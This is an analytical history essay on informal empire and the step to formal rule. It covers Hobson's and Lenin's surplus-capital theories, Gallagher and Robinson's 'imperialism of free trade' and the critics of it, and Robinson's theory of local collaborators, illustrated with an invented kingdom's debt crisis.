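# Informal Empire, Local Collaborators and the Step to Formal Rule

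## Formal rule, informal influence and how empire was explained before 1953

An empire is a relationship in which one state controls the political life of another society. Historians call this formal rule when the controlling state holds sovereignty over the territory, or at least visibly runs the government, as Britain did in India. They usually call it informal empire when the controlling state leaves the other country legally independent but has a lasting influence on its policy through trade, loans, treaties, advisers or the threat of force. The imperial power in either case is called the metropole.

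In the last quarter of the nineteenth century, the balance shifted quickly from informal influence to formal rule. Colonial powers held about 11 percent of Africa in 1876 and about 90 percent in 1900. Europeans had traded on many of its coasts for decades, and lent money to some of its governments, without feeling much need to govern. Historians have long argued about why that changed. In the first half of the twentieth century, the best-known explanation placed the cause in the metropole, the colonising country, and particularly in capital that could not be invested profitably there. The British historians Gallagher and Robinson (1953) disputed this in *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, arguing that Britain had always preferred informal control and annexed territory where such control fell short. Robinson later traced these failures to the metropole's bargains with local collaborators, a neutral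 term here for people who worked with an outside power for their own reasons.

### Between independence and annexation

Writers around 1900 thought of control as a matter of degree, and *Reconstructing imperialism* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several of them. The English economist John A. Hobson described a "sliding scale of diplomatic language" that ran from spheres of influence through protectorates to outright seizure. Paul Reinsch, an American political scientist, placed Britain's "veiled protectorate" in Egypt near one end and the directly governed crown colonies at the other. Charles Conant, an American financial journalist who wanted his country to expand in the Pacific, thought it "a matter of detail" whether the United States took territory, protected nominally independent rulers or relied only on naval stations and diplomats.

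| Form of control | What the outside power gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial treaty | Trade terms that the other government carries out itself | France, as Russia's lender, extracted trade concessions in a treaty of 1905 |
| Consul | An official on the spot who protects traders and can call on the navy | In 1851 the British consul John Beecroft helped to bring about a naval attack that replaced the ruler of Lagos |
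| Treaty port | A harbour open to foreign trade, where foreigners live under their own consuls' law | Shanghai, after China's treaty of 1842 with Britain |
| Resident adviser | Standing advice at court that the ruler has promised to follow | Perak, in Malaya, where from 1874 the sultan had to act on a British Resident's advice except on religion and custom |
| Financial control | Foreign supervision or collection of revenue, usually for creditors | The Ottoman Public Debt Administration, which from 1881 collected several taxes for European bondholders |
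| Protectorate | Foreign relations, and often much of the administration, while the local ruler keeps the throne | Tunisia under France from 1881 |
| Annexation | Sovereignty itself | Lagos again, a British colony from 1861 |

The order is only rough. A commercial treaty need not amount to empire. Russia in 1905 was a great power with an empire of its own, and conceding trade terms to France, its creditor, did not make it a French dependency. A debt administration with its own tax collectors may control a country more tightly than a protectorate that exists mostly on paper. Nor does a country have to pass through every form in turn. Lagos went from consul to colony in ten years, while other places kept the same status for a century or moved back towards independence. Military occupation is hard to place, because foreign troops and officials may run a government while the old ruler and flag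 remain. Where they do so openly, it makes most sense to treat the result as formal rule.

People described informal empire long before it had a settled name. Around 1870 Herman Merivale, the senior official at the India Office in London, called Britain's position between India and Japan "almost an empire, in all but in name". Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, traces the term to the economic historian Charles Ryle Fay, who coined it in the early 1930s with Argentina in mind. Britain had just returned to tariffs and had to decide what it owed to countries outside its empire that depended on selling to it. As Fay described it, merchants and shipping lines largely created the informal empire, while British naval power and prestige kept order in the background. He did not consider it political control.

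### Surplus capital: Hobson and Lenin

Hobson's *Imperialism, A Study* (1902) gave the economic explanation its classic form. Hobson criticized the new annexations, but much of the reasoning came from people who welcomed them. Conant had argued in 1898, as Johnson recounts, that the industrial countries were saving more than they could use. He rejected redistribution, new demand at home and war as ways to absorb the surplus, and settled on equipping undeveloped countries with the means of production and exchange. Conant later designed the currency of the American colony in the Philippines.

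Hobson's explanation starts with the distribution of income. Workers would buy more if they had the money, but the rich receive more than they can spend and save the rest almost automatically. These savings finance more factories, which produce more than the home market will buy at a profitable price. Firms combine into trusts to escape price-cutting, which makes the problem worse. A trust closes its weaker mills and needs less capital, while its larger profits give its owners still more to invest. The surplus goods and capital then have to go abroad. Hobson's clearest example was the United States. Its exports of manufactures rose from about £31 million in 1890 to £88 million in 1900, and it acquired Hawaii and the Philippines in 1898.

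None of this yet explains annexation, since, as Hobson conceded, a nation could trade with another country or invest there without owning it. He explained annexation by competition. The American trust-makers were protectionists who wanted something close to a monopoly abroad, and German and British competitors would drive them to seek special political relations with the markets they prized most. Hobson attributed a similar argument to British imperialists, who held that rivals were annexing territory and then closing it to British trade, so Britain had to annex it first. The theory therefore depends a good deal on the end of free trade. While Britain had few industrial competitors and markets stayed open, it could place its surplus abroad without annexing territory.

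Hobson's own evidence showed that colonies made poor markets, so he had to explain why a government would pay for them. He argued that financiers, shipbuilders and arms manufacturers profited from expansion and had a strong hold on politics, while the public met the bill. His remedy was to use higher wages or taxes to move the surplus to people who would spend it, so that the home market would absorb the goods. He pointed out that more than a quarter of Britain's town population lived below the standard needed for bare physical efficiency, so many wants at home were still unmet.

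In a later chapter on politics, Hobson also described a more gradual route to empire. Profit-seekers would draw their governments along a "slippery path" of commercial treaties, leases, and railway and mining concessions, and political interference would grow with each step. He expected this to happen in China. His account is close to a theory of how informal influence turns into formal rule, but taken literally, it does not allow for countries where treaties and concessions accumulated without any annexation.

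Vladimir Lenin, in *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, written in 1916, accepted the surplus-capital explanation but rejected the remedy of raising living standards at home. If capitalism raised the living standards of the masses instead of exporting its surplus, he wrote, "it would not be capitalism". He argued that monopoly had displaced free competition, and that a few large banks had merged with large industrial firms into what Marxists called finance capital. The export of capital had become more characteristic than the export of goods. The great powers had also finished dividing up the world's territory, so a power that wanted more land had to take it from another, and uneven growth made that likely. German output of pig iron rose from 4.9 million tons in 1892 to 17.6 million in 1912, while Britain's rose only from 6.8 to 9 million, yet Britain had the larger colonial empire.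 Lenin thought that, under capitalism, only war could close such a gap between industrial strength and colonial possessions.

Karl Kautsky, the leading Marxist theorist of the previous generation, had disagreed. He held that annexation was a policy that finance capital preferred, and that the powers might one day drop it and exploit the world jointly. Lenin dismissed this as a fable. If Kautsky was right, states can choose between influence and rule, and something other than capitalism itself must explain the choice. Some of Lenin's own evidence suggests that they could choose, because it shows creditors gaining advantages abroad without governing anyone. He quoted a 1913 Berlin banking review on what creditors obtained in return for loans to foreign governments: a favourable treaty clause, a coaling station, a contract to build a harbour, or an order for guns.

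The American historian William Langer thought in 1935 that the theory hardly fitted the annexations at all; Johnson quotes his verdict that "the export of capital seems to have little to do with territorial expansion". Lenin's own figures partly support him. Around 1910 French investors had about 23 of their 35 billion marks of foreign capital in Europe, much of it in Russia, and only 8 billion in Asia, Africa and Australia, although France had by then taken an enormous territory in Africa. More than half of British foreign capital was in the Americas. The timing is also a problem for the theory, because Lenin dated the really large outflows of capital to the first years of the twentieth century, when the partition of Africa was nearly over.

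Johnson replies that critics of this kind have tested the wrong claim, since Lenin dated the imperialist epoch from 1898 at the earliest and wanted to explain the coming struggle over territory that the powers had already divided. This seems fair, but Lenin also wrote that the rapid growth of French finance capital gave rise to the burst of colonial annexation from the 1880s onwards, and Langer's objection applies to that claim. If Johnson's defence does succeed, the best-known economic theory of empire explains little about why governments annexed so much of Africa before 1898.

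Part of the disagreement was over the word "imperialism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* entry explains that it had meant military domination and sovereignty over territory until Lenin's analysis shifted attention to economic exploitation. Langer wanted to keep it for the appropriation of land, and warned that any wider use ended in "nebulous concepts and bloodless abstractions". His definition leaves out most of what is in the table above, but his warning has some force. If every commercial advantage counts as informal empire, nobody can say when influence has failed, because it wasn't supposed to achieve anything in particular.

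### Rivals and local crises

In 1986 Michael Doyle, an American political scientist, sorted explanations of empire by where they put the cause. Hobson and Lenin belong to the metropolitan family because they place the pressure to expand inside the expanding country. The standard complaint, which Johnson reports, is that such accounts show empire spreading outwards as if nothing people did in the places it reached made any difference.

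In Doyle's systemic family of explanations, relations between powers cause empire. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, gave a very general version in 1979: "Weakness invites control; strength tempts one to exercise it". Waltz also found it odd that capitalism should cause something so much older than itself, though Hobson and Lenin were writing about the empires of their own day. So general a cause hardly varies. Britain outgunned Lagos as thoroughly in 1851 as in 1861, so the imbalance alone cannot explain why annexation came at the later date. Rivalry explains the timing better, because a power that is content with influence while it has a region to itself may annex the region to keep out a new competitor. Lenin also held that powers seized land partly to weaken an adversary, so the families overlap more than Doyle's scheme suggests.

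The peripheral family of explanations starts in the country taken over. Its government goes bankrupt, loses control of the army, or falls to people who want the foreigners gone, and an outside power steps in to protect its interests. Of the three families, this one explains the most about timing and about why one country lost its independence while a similar neighbour kept it. Johnson records the objection that it can seem to blame empire on those who suffered it. The objection is factual as well as moral, because foreigners often helped to cause the local crisis. Hobson described traders, concession hunters and gun sellers wrecking the institutions of places such as Samoa, and concluded that "civilised" governments could not leave such contact in private hands.

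### The question and its tests

In 1940 the Australian historian Keith Hancock asked, in a passage that Attard quotes, whether there was a logic to why the frontier of trade and "the frontier of imperial rule" coincided in some places but not in others. He observed that if rule had always followed trade, most of the world would have been British red on the map, rather than a quarter of it.

The peripheral explanation offers one such logic, and it can be stated precisely enough for evidence to count against it. An outside power works through local partners who deliver policy, order or access. Breakdown occurs when a partner is no longer able or willing to deliver. Takeover is the change from informal influence to formal rule, by annexation, protectorate or occupation. The questions to test are whether formal rule follows when indirect influence fails, and whether that failure causes it.

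Takeovers that came soon after local collaboration broke down support the view that the breakdown led to formal rule. A breakdown without a takeover is evidence against it, since it means that failure is not enough by itself and that something else, perhaps the expense or a rival's opposition, decides the outcome. A takeover while the local partner was still delivering what the empire wanted is more damaging, because it means that failure was not even necessary. The cases have to include countries that kept their independence, because a study of colonies alone would miss the breakdowns that did not lead to a takeover.

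Knowing the order of events does not establish what caused the annexation. The outside power may have broken its own partner by imposing debts or demands that no local government could meet and survive. A rival's arrival may have encouraged a local ruler to defy the metropole and, separately, frightened the metropole into annexing. Officials who have already decided to annex a country also have an incentive to report that its government has collapsed. The argument therefore needs evidence of breakdown from before the takeover, such as missed debt payments, a mutiny or a treaty the local government has repudiated, and not just the annexing power's own justification. Otherwise it is circular, because it uses the annexation as proof that influence had failed.

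If surplus capital drove takeovers, they should come where investors had most at stake and when business at home was slack, whether or not the local partner was still providing what the foreign power wanted. If rivalry drove them, they should follow a competitor's moves. Often a debt crisis, a nervous rival and a failing government occur within the same few years, and such cases do little to separate the explanations. Cases with some of these conditions but not the others are more informative, such as when a government fails its foreign patrons and no rival is involved, or when a country deep in debt to foreign investors continues to govern itself.

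## The imperialism of free trade: Gallagher and Robinson's argument and its critics

When Gallagher and Robinson wrote their article, most historians thought that British policy had changed direction around 1880. Before then, they believed, free-trading governments had found colonies a burden and expected to lose them. Afterwards, confidence in free trade declined, ministers became enthusiastic about empire, and Britain took a large part of Africa. Hobson and Lenin, who deplored the late annexations, agreed with the patriotic historians who admired them that policy had changed.

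Gallagher and Robinson were young Cambridge historians who had served in the Second World War. Robinson later recalled, according to Attard, that they wrote partly as socialists, reacting against the complacency of Oxford's historians of the Commonwealth. The Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe, also led them to think about how one country might become dependent on another without being conquered.

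### Expansion with and without annexation

Gallagher and Robinson began with annexations that contradicted the usual account of the mid-nineteenth century as an anti-imperial period. Between 1841 and 1851, Britain took Hong Kong, Sind, the Punjab and Labuan in Asia, Natal and the Gold Coast in Africa, and New Zealand. Over the next twenty years it extended its control to Lower Burma, Lagos, Basutoland and several other territories, and founded new colonies in Queensland and British Columbia. In 1865 a committee on West Africa argued for giving up all but one of the British settlements there, but the settlements kept growing while the committee met.

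Most British expansion, however, took place where Britain did not rule. Gallagher and Robinson compared studying only the colonies to judging an iceberg by the part above the water. According to them, more than twenty million people left the British Isles between 1812 and 1914, and nearly 70 percent of them went outside the empire. Between 1815 and 1880 Britain built up about £1,187 million in credit abroad, no more than a sixth of it in the formal empire. By 1913 foreign investment had reached £3,975 million, and the empire's share was still somewhat less than half. The empire did not buy much more than a third of Britain's exports in any year of the century.

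These figures show that British business reached much further than British rule, but the claim that Britain also influenced the governments concerned needs separate evidence. *Widening The Gap*, a conference paper the historian John Darwin wrote about fifty years later, puts Europe's share of British exports at 40 percent in 1840 and 41 percent in 1900, yet nobody counts France or Germany as a British dependency.

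Gallagher and Robinson defined imperialism as "a sufficient political function" of the process that brought new regions into the expanding British economy. They meant that Britain used as much political power in a region as it needed to make trade and investment secure there. Where the local government already kept order and let foreigners do business, Britain needed little or none, so economic expansion did not have to involve imperialism. Britain also sometimes used power where it had little trade, to protect a route or a more valuable region nearby.

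South Africa was their example of this strategic use. From 1852 to 1877 Britain dominated the Boer republics, the inland states of Dutch-speaking settlers, without ruling them, through their dependence on British ports. It kept them dependent by annexing Natal in 1843 and then repeatedly blocking their way to the Indian Ocean. Annexing one territory therefore helped make informal control of another possible. This complicates the idea that Britain took over territories when local collaboration failed, since it could have wanted Natal's coast even if nothing had gone wrong with a local partner there.

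The degree of control, they wrote, tended to vary with six conditions:

- how much the territory was worth economically;
- how strong its political institutions were;
- how willing its rulers were to work with Britain's commercial or strategic aims;
- how well its society could cope with economic change without outside control;
- how far politics at home and abroad permitted Britain to intervene;
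- how far European rivals left Britain a free hand.

Several of their cases show what happened when a condition was missing. British business turned the cotton-growing American South into something like a colonial economy, and investors hoped to do the same in the Midwest, but the United States was too strong politically. Its industrial regions campaigned successfully for tariffs that Britain could not stop. Russia sold Britain useful quantities of grain but refused free trade. Britain could not force the Russians to accept it, so it tried to develop grain supplies from the Ottoman Empire, where its diplomats had more leverage. Britain had great leverage in Brazil for a time. The British navy had carried the Portuguese royal family there to escape Napoleon, and in 1810 the British representative obtained a treaty that taxed British imports at a lower rate than Portugal's own.

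The list is sensible, but Gallagher and Robinson did not weight the conditions or say what should happen when they conflict, so a historian who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a condition to account for it. They did say which method British governments tried first. They summarised Victorian policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary", and applied this to the whole century. In their view, mid-Victorian ministers annexed less often than their successors because informal methods sufficed more often then, and became less adequate as foreign competition grew.

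The best evidence for the rule is that late Victorian governments tried hard to avoid governing Africa. In 1888 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, refused to help British missions in Nyasaland because the sacrifices would be tremendous and the gain very doubtful. Between 1884 and 1886 Britain recognised other powers' territorial claims in return for free trade and access, which left those powers with the cost of ruling. It also chartered private companies to administer new regions at their own expense. A government controlled by Hobson's financiers and arms makers would probably not have made these choices if those groups wanted annexation, as they may have done.

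### Structures that wore out

Robinson worked out his theory of collaboration only in later essays, but "The Imperialism of Free Trade" (1953) already explains why informal control might fail. Britain opens a country to trade, by treaty or by force. The new trade enriches some groups and ruins others, while foreign loans and demands for reform strain the government. As the government weakens, it becomes less able to protect the foreign interests that depend on it. Britain then has to give it increasing support, and may end up replacing it. In "totally non-European areas", Gallagher and Robinson wrote, local structures "tended to wear out and even collapse with use". Their main example was Egypt, where foreign lending and financial supervision helped provoke the revolt that preceded the British occupation of 1882.

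On this account, the outside power helps cause the failure it later cites as its reason for intervening. The account also allows for a breakdown that does not lead to formal rule. British wars against China, beginning in 1840 and 1857, put Chinese society under great strain, as the enormous Taiping Rebellion showed. The British government treated China's weakness as an embarrassment and worked to prop up the government in Peking instead of replacing it.

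The contrast with regions of European settlement seems too sharp. Gallagher and Robinson thought Britain could relax its control in Canada and Latin America because strong governments grew up there. Yet they also held that British trade had helped push Argentina into civil war in the early nineteenth century. Foreign trade could evidently disrupt a society of European descent too, and whether its government recovered must have depended on something more specific than where its people came from.

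In 1961 Gallagher and Robinson extended their argument in *Africa and the Victorians*, written with Alice Denny. They argued that the early Victorians expected private enterprise to carry out most of the expansion. According to a passage on The Victorian Web, they described empire as merely "an auxiliary" in Victorian thinking, much as the liberal state was at home. Merchants would find partners abroad, both sides would prosper, and liberal reform would follow. Britain would use its power at the start, to break down tariffs and monopolies, and occasionally afterwards.

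By the 1860s and 1870s this plan had disappointed its supporters in Asia and Africa. In another extract that The Victorian Web reproduces, Robinson and Gallagher concluded that Britain had found "no effective westernising collaborators" among Confucian and Islamic rulers. Officials learned from this, and from the Indian revolt of 1857, that pressing too hard for reform could bring down the government that was supposed to carry it out. After 1860 British governments eased their demands on China for fear of becoming involved in governing it. The prejudice against acquiring more territory in Asia and Africa grew stronger just before the partition of Africa began.

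That made the partition hard to explain. Sutton (2025), in *Revisiting Approaches to British Imperialism*, sets out the book's answer, which relies on what Robinson and Gallagher called the official mind, the shared outlook and inherited rules of the small group who made policy. This group cared a great deal about India and the route to it but little about tropical Africa, and the African conquests were "little more than by-products" of a search for security in the Mediterranean and the East. The 1953 article had already outlined this argument. Once Britain was in Egypt, it secured Uganda and the rest of the Nile Valley, while surrendering some West African claims to France and part of East Africa to Germany.

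If this is right, a breakdown in one country can lead to a takeover in another. Britain's motive for taking Uganda came from Egypt and did not depend on a partner failing in Uganda. Anyone testing the argument therefore has to ask whose failure came before an annexation, since it may not have been the annexed government's. The explanation also covers only some regions. Sutton cites another historian, Sanderson, who objects that it does not properly explain the annexations in West and tropical Africa.

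### Whether Britain had such a policy

The article's main theme went largely unchallenged for fifteen years. Then Platt (1968), in *The Imperialism of Free Trade: Some Reservations*, denied that mid-Victorian governments had ever held the policy that Gallagher and Robinson attributed to them. Platt argued that the phrase "imperialism of free trade" could mean something only if ministers believed that promoting British commerce in this way was part of their job. He thought that this broader view of government's role developed later, and that Gallagher and Robinson had read it back into the middle of the century.

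Gallagher and Robinson had a partial answer. Ministers often spoke against expansion, but many were objecting to the burden of ruling, and a government that does not want to rule may still want control. In 1845 the foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, said that Britain would not "view with indifference" another power's protectorate over Pacific islands that Britain itself had declined to protect. This is better evidence against the older belief in Victorian indifference than against Platt. Lord Clarendon, who held the same office in 1870, called British interests in China strictly commercial, or political only so far as protecting commerce required. Gallagher and Robinson quoted this as evidence of restraint in the service of trade, but a minister with a narrow idea of his duties could equally have said it. Their examples show that British governments sometimes used force or pressure to help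 trade, but they are weaker evidence of a settled preference that lasted for a century.

Darwin found British policy too inconsistent for such a preference to explain. Between 1838 and 1840, the government ruled out expansion in New Zealand and then accepted it. In South Africa it advanced the frontier and then pulled it back between 1842 and 1854, and again, more abruptly, between 1877 and 1881. Before the revolt of 1857, governors in India annexed territory despite London's vetoes and then received its grudging approval. British troops invaded Afghanistan in 1879 after telegrams were misread. Traders were also not the only group asking for help. Missionaries wanted protection for their converts, opponents of slavery wanted naval action that disrupted commerce, and settlers drew the army into frontier wars that cost millions of pounds.

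Darwin called this confusion of interests "chaotic pluralism". Sutton objects that this is itself a grand theory, in which the empire defies explanation, and that it never accounts for why Britain expanded at all. Sutton makes much the same complaint about Robinson and Gallagher, who explained decisions by what officials thought was the national interest but didn't explain where officials got that idea. Sutton offers a Marxist explanation, in which imperialism is one way states try to manage the recurring crises of capitalist society.

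The account of how local governments broke down can hold even if most of this criticism is right, because lenders can ruin a treasury and treaties can discredit a ruler whether or not anyone in London has a plan. The argument needs London's preference for informal control to explain why a country whose government still cooperates would stay independent. If London had no steady preference, or could not make its own governors follow one, even a reliable partner might lose its independence.

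### Influence and the word "empire"

Other critics accepted much of the evidence but disputed the name. When Fay first used the term "informal empire", it did not imply political control. Hancock called it "only empire by metaphor", as Attard recounts, and preferred Adam Smith's image of a great commercial republic because it suggested exchange between equals. Gallagher and Robinson gave Fay's term a political meaning. In their account, British power opened markets, trade strengthened British influence, and local people who profited from the trade used their political weight to maintain the connection.

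Harry Ferns, a Canadian historian whom Fay had helped to supervise, published an article on Britain's informal empire in Argentina three months after Gallagher and Robinson's, still using "informal empire" in Fay's sense. He soon rejected their new meaning. In 1960 he wrote that if imperialism involves control through the use of political power, then the verdict on Britain's conduct towards Argentina was "unquestionably 'Not Guilty'". Martin Lynn later raised a similar doubt about West Africa. He thought the problem was less the evidence than whether informal influence could amount to imperialism "in any real sense".

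Attard argues that Gallagher and Robinson failed to separate acts of the British state, such as sending a gunboat or imposing a treaty, from choices made by local governments. A government might court British investors because its own supporters wanted railways and export markets, and Britain may have done nothing to bring this about. In Argentina, local leaders welcomed foreign trade and capital of their own accord, so Britain had little need to use its power to open the market.

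One reply is that power can shape a choice without dictating it. The historians Peter Cain and Anthony Hopkins borrowed the idea of structural power from Susan Strange, a scholar of international relations, and applied it to Britain's hold on capital, credit and information, which a weaker state could ignore only at great risk. A president of Uruguay in the 1890s apparently felt this kind of power when he compared himself to "the manager of a great ranch, whose board of directors is in London". His remark is good evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show that anyone in London ever gave him an instruction he would otherwise have refused, which Ferns's test requires.

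The dispute over the word matters less for explaining takeovers than its length might suggest. Even a government that welcomed British capital for its own reasons could stop welcoming it, and Britain would then have to decide what to do. But the dispute does affect what counts as a failure of influence. If Britain had never controlled a country's policy, a tariff or default that Britain disliked is not evidence that control had broken down.

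Later historians kept Gallagher and Robinson's wide view of British expansion but dropped much of their account of how it worked. Gallagher himself, lecturing at Oxford in 1974, called it a "world system" of which the colonies were only the visible part. He still thought that it worked informally when possible and through rule only when necessary. Darwin used the same name in later books but loosened the connection between trade and rule. Attard notes that Darwin placed Argentina among colonies of "commercial preeminence", which is close to what Fay had meant. Darwin also stopped describing the self-governing settler colonies as collaborators, arguing that British authority there rested on explicit consent. The term "informal empire" has outlasted these revisions. Andrew Thompson, who in 1992 called Britain's informal empire in Argentina "in essence a myth", later conceded that the idea was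 still worth debating.

### The most that Britain could get

Darwin raised the objection most relevant to takeovers in *Imperialism and the Victorians* (1997). He accepted that informal imperialism existed but denied that it reflected a preference. He argued that in the regions where historians usually find it, informal empire was "the maximum influence that Victorian governments could exert" (quoted in Attard), rather than the most they wanted.

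His later paper gives the evidence for this shortage of power. Darwin points out that Britain had to rely on alliances with other great powers in the Near East. By the 1850s Russia and France limited what Britain could do in East Asia, and in the 1860s it could not seriously consider intervening in Japan's civil war. In Latin America its navy could blockade a port for a while, but there is little sign that Britain could make Argentina, Peru or Brazil change their economic policies.

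The clearest test of Gallagher and Robinson's argument is a country whose government still delivers what Britain wants, and which Britain could annex cheaply and without a quarrel with another power. If they are right, Britain will leave it alone, because influence is working and ruling costs more. If influence was only ever a second best, the country is at risk of annexation, because the obstacles that protected it have gone. The two views are much harder to tell apart in other circumstances. Both imply no takeover when annexation is out of reach, and both can explain one when the local government has failed and nobody stands in the way. Britain's long restraint in Latin America is therefore compatible with either view, and is not good evidence that Britain preferred influence to rule.

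On the strongest reading of Darwin's objection, opportunity alone would be enough for a takeover. Some evidence counts against this. Britain had turned down protectorates over Pacific islands by 1845, when Aberdeen warned other powers away from them, and Salisbury's government was slow to take on commitments in central Africa. Robinson and Gallagher also found that British officials eased their pressure on China because they feared having to govern it. Wanting more influence is also different from wanting to rule, since a minister could want lower Brazilian tariffs without wanting to govern Brazil.

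A weaker reading is more plausible, and Gallagher and Robinson had already allowed for most of it. Two of their six conditions concern Britain's freedom to act, and they wrote that Britain used its power on uncooperative states only when "their relative weakness allows". Their slogan about informal control omits this qualification, which is probably one reason it is so often quoted without it. On the weaker reading, a failure of influence gives the metropole a motive for takeover, but whether it acts depends on the local government's strength, the attitude of rival powers and its own domestic politics.

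This makes the argument more believable but harder to test, because the same event can supply both the motive and the opportunity for a takeover. A government whose army has mutinied can no longer protect foreign interests or put up much of a fight. If an outside power then takes over, it may have acted because its partner had failed or because that partner had become easy to conquer. Historians can separate the two explanations in cases where a ruler refuses to cooperate while his army is still sound, or goes on cooperating after he has lost the means to resist.

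## Robinson's theory of collaboration

In 1953 Gallagher and Robinson wrote that local governments tended to wear out under British pressure. They said less about the people who ran those governments and why they had worked with Britain. Robinson took this up in two later essays. "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism" appeared in 1972 in *Studies in the theory of imperialism*. "The Excentric Idea of Imperialism, with or without Empire" came out of a 1983 conference, whose papers Mommsen and Osterhammel (1986) published as *Imperialism and after*. Robinson used "excentric" as the opposite of "Eurocentric", to describe an explanation centred outside Europe.

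Brewer's chapter *Classes and Politics in the Third World*, in a survey of Marxist theories of imperialism, summarises both essays. In Robinson's view, imperial governments wanted the greatest return at the least cost and risk, so they used local people and resources wherever they could, and reluctantly imposed formal rule when this stopped working. How soon it stopped working depended on the local society. Robinson therefore explained differences between regions by the structure of their societies, and changes in imperialism over time by changes in local politics.

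### A few officials and millions of subjects

In the 1972 essay, Robinson asked how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had managed to manipulate the varied societies of Africa and Asia, and how small nationalist elites later persuaded the pro-consuls to leave. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues quote this passage in *Cooperation and Empire*.

According to the textbook *Ways of the World with Sources*, French West Africa had about 15 million people in the late 1930s, in an area eight times the size of France, and just 385 French administrators, or one for about every 39,000 people. Under these administrators were more than 50,000 African "chiefs", or about one for every 300 people.

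Better weapons help to explain how Europeans won battles, but they explain less about how Europeans governed afterwards. Governing required knowing who owned which field, what each household could pay in tax, and whose word would settle a dispute. Local people supplied this knowledge, along with the authority and most of the staff. The historian Jürgen Osterhammel, whom Bührer and colleagues cite, finds it completely implausible that Europeans could have expanded with so few people while ignorant of the societies around them. In India, local people supplied most of the soldiers too. According to Brewer's summary of Robinson's view, Indians were divided, and they both carried out and paid for the conquest of their own country.

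These figures show that the French could not have governed without chiefs, but not that the chiefs had much bargaining power. A chief whom the French had appointed and could dismiss at will might have had almost none. The theory applies best where a local ruler could have refused to cooperate and the refusal would have been expensive for the outside power.

### Two bargains at once

In the collaborative bargain, the outside power offers things that a local ruler cannot easily get at home, such as loans, arms, trade, or protection against a rival. In return, the ruler offers policy, order or access, for example by lowering a tariff, guarding a road or keeping another power's agents out. In the late eighteenth century, the ruler of Hyderabad, in southern India, would cooperate with the first British diplomats there only if they provided troops against his Indian enemies. According to Bührer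 and colleagues, his court saw the British as potential clients, or auxiliaries at best.

Some people collaborated without thinking well of the foreigners they served. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had worked for the Mughal emperors and the rulers of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. But he described how the East India Company's officials were draining Bengal of its wealth, and thought they would never understand Indian principles of government. The exchange was also usually unequal. Reifeld, summarising the 1986 essay, writes that Robinson thought no single interpretation of imperialism could be ranked above the others. Robinson recommended studying what form cooperation took and how each side judged the deal.

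A collaborator must also keep a bargain with his own society. Landowners, soldiers, priests and taxpayers obey him in return for protection, offices, bearable taxes or respect for custom. Their obedience makes him useful to foreigners. A foreign government pays a sultan, for example, because his order will open the road to the interior. If he concedes so much that his subjects stop obeying him, he can no longer open it.

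Local politics also influence who collaborates. In *The politics of collaboration*, Beach studied the many Africans who sided with the Europeans in South Mashonaland, in what is now Zimbabwe. Beach traced their choices partly to six years of European penetration and partly to events of the previous century, which differed from one group to the next. These choices greatly affected the risings of 1896–7, because the collaborators safeguarded the Victoria District and the country around it.

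Robinson added a third level. Brewer reports that Robinson thought imperialism rested on contracts between the European powers, such as the conventions that divided Africa, as well as on those between imperialists and collaborators and between collaborators and their subjects. Rivalry between the powers matters in the theory because it changes the terms a collaborator can get. While two powers compete for a ruler's favour, he can ask for more and concede less. Once they agree which of them may deal with him, he loses this advantage because he can bargain with only one.

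### A loan and a tax

An invented kingdom shows how the two bargains can conflict. Its ruler collects £100,000 a year, of which £60,000 comes from a land tax and the rest mostly from customs. He spends all of it on his army, his court and allowances for the provincial nobles, who collect the land tax and keep the villages quiet.

Suppose foreign bankers lend a local ruler £200,000 at 7 percent to build a harbour. He covers the £14,000 annual interest with £10,000 in extra customs revenue from the harbour and £4,000 in cuts to court spending. He can keep his bargain with the foreigners, who get their interest and a place to unload ships, without breaking his bargain with his own society, because nobody in the provinces pays more tax.

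A few years later the foreign consul presses him to build a railway, and he borrows another £300,000 at 8 percent. The railway will earn nothing for years, while the interest costs £24,000 a year. To cover the interest from the land tax, he has to raise the tax by 40 percent. The nobles would accept a 20 percent increase, which would bring in £12,000, but they refuse to enforce more. When he orders the full increase anyway, the provinces that used to supply a third of the tax send him nothing. The others pay the new rate, and he collects £56,000, less than before the increase.

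His total revenue is now £106,000, and he owes his creditors £38,000. If he pays them, he has £68,000 left for an army, a court and nobles that cost £96,000. If he pays his own supporters first, the creditors get £10,000.

The ruler can keep both bargains only if foreign demands stay below a ceiling. The ceiling is his ordinary revenue, plus the extra tax that local society will bear and any outside subsidy, minus what he must spend to keep his supporters. Before the tax revolt, it was £110,000 plus £12,000 minus £96,000, or £26,000, and his creditors wanted £38,000. Neither real rulers nor their creditors could calculate it so exactly, which is one reason foreigners asked for too much. Some demands, such as exempting foreigners from local courts, also reduced a ruler's prestige, a loss that never appeared in his accounts.

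The kind of help the ruler gets also matters. If the foreign power sends troops to subdue the provinces and charges him for them, his debts grow and his subjects see foreign soldiers collecting his taxes. If the creditors had instead agreed to halve the interest on the railway loan, he would have needed only another £12,000, which the nobles were willing to collect.

### After a breakdown

In Robinson's account, as Brewer gives it, the imperialists eventually had to choose between retreating and taking over to begin "reconstructing collaboration from the inside". The logic of the bargain suggests that they could first try two less drastic options. They could accept less, as the creditors do when they reduce the interest, or look for another collaborator, perhaps the ruler's brother or one of his generals. But a replacement may be in a weaker position than the man he replaces. If he arrives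 on a foreign warship, the nobles know whom he owes his throne to, and he may need foreign troops to keep it.

Whether a government takes over depends partly on the cost of governing. In the invented kingdom, a garrison and a staff of foreign officials would cost £40,000 a year, so taking over just to recover £28,000 of unpaid interest would not be worthwhile. A government that took over anyway would need another reason, such as a nearby naval route, or would have to believe it could raise far more revenue than the old ruler.

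After taking over, the outside power still depends on local people, but it gains the right to appoint and dismiss them and to hand out land and offices. It can therefore promote collaborators who would never have gained power on their own. How far it went in changing local structures varied with the balance of power. At one extreme, colonial governors "demolished indigenous structures" and "imposed the most inordinate terms"; Robinson gave Congo-Brazzaville as an example. More often, they altered local structures but kept them, and made them supply most of the staff and funding.

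Colonial governments also used a great deal of force. Bührer and colleagues write that when cooperation failed, the colonial state usually tried to enforce it violently. They write that violence and cooperation often occurred together and affected different classes differently. They add that the state was still relatively weak, which left local agents some freedom to act. The bargains could therefore break down again under formal rule. Robinson explained the end of empire in much the same way as its beginnings.

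### Settlers

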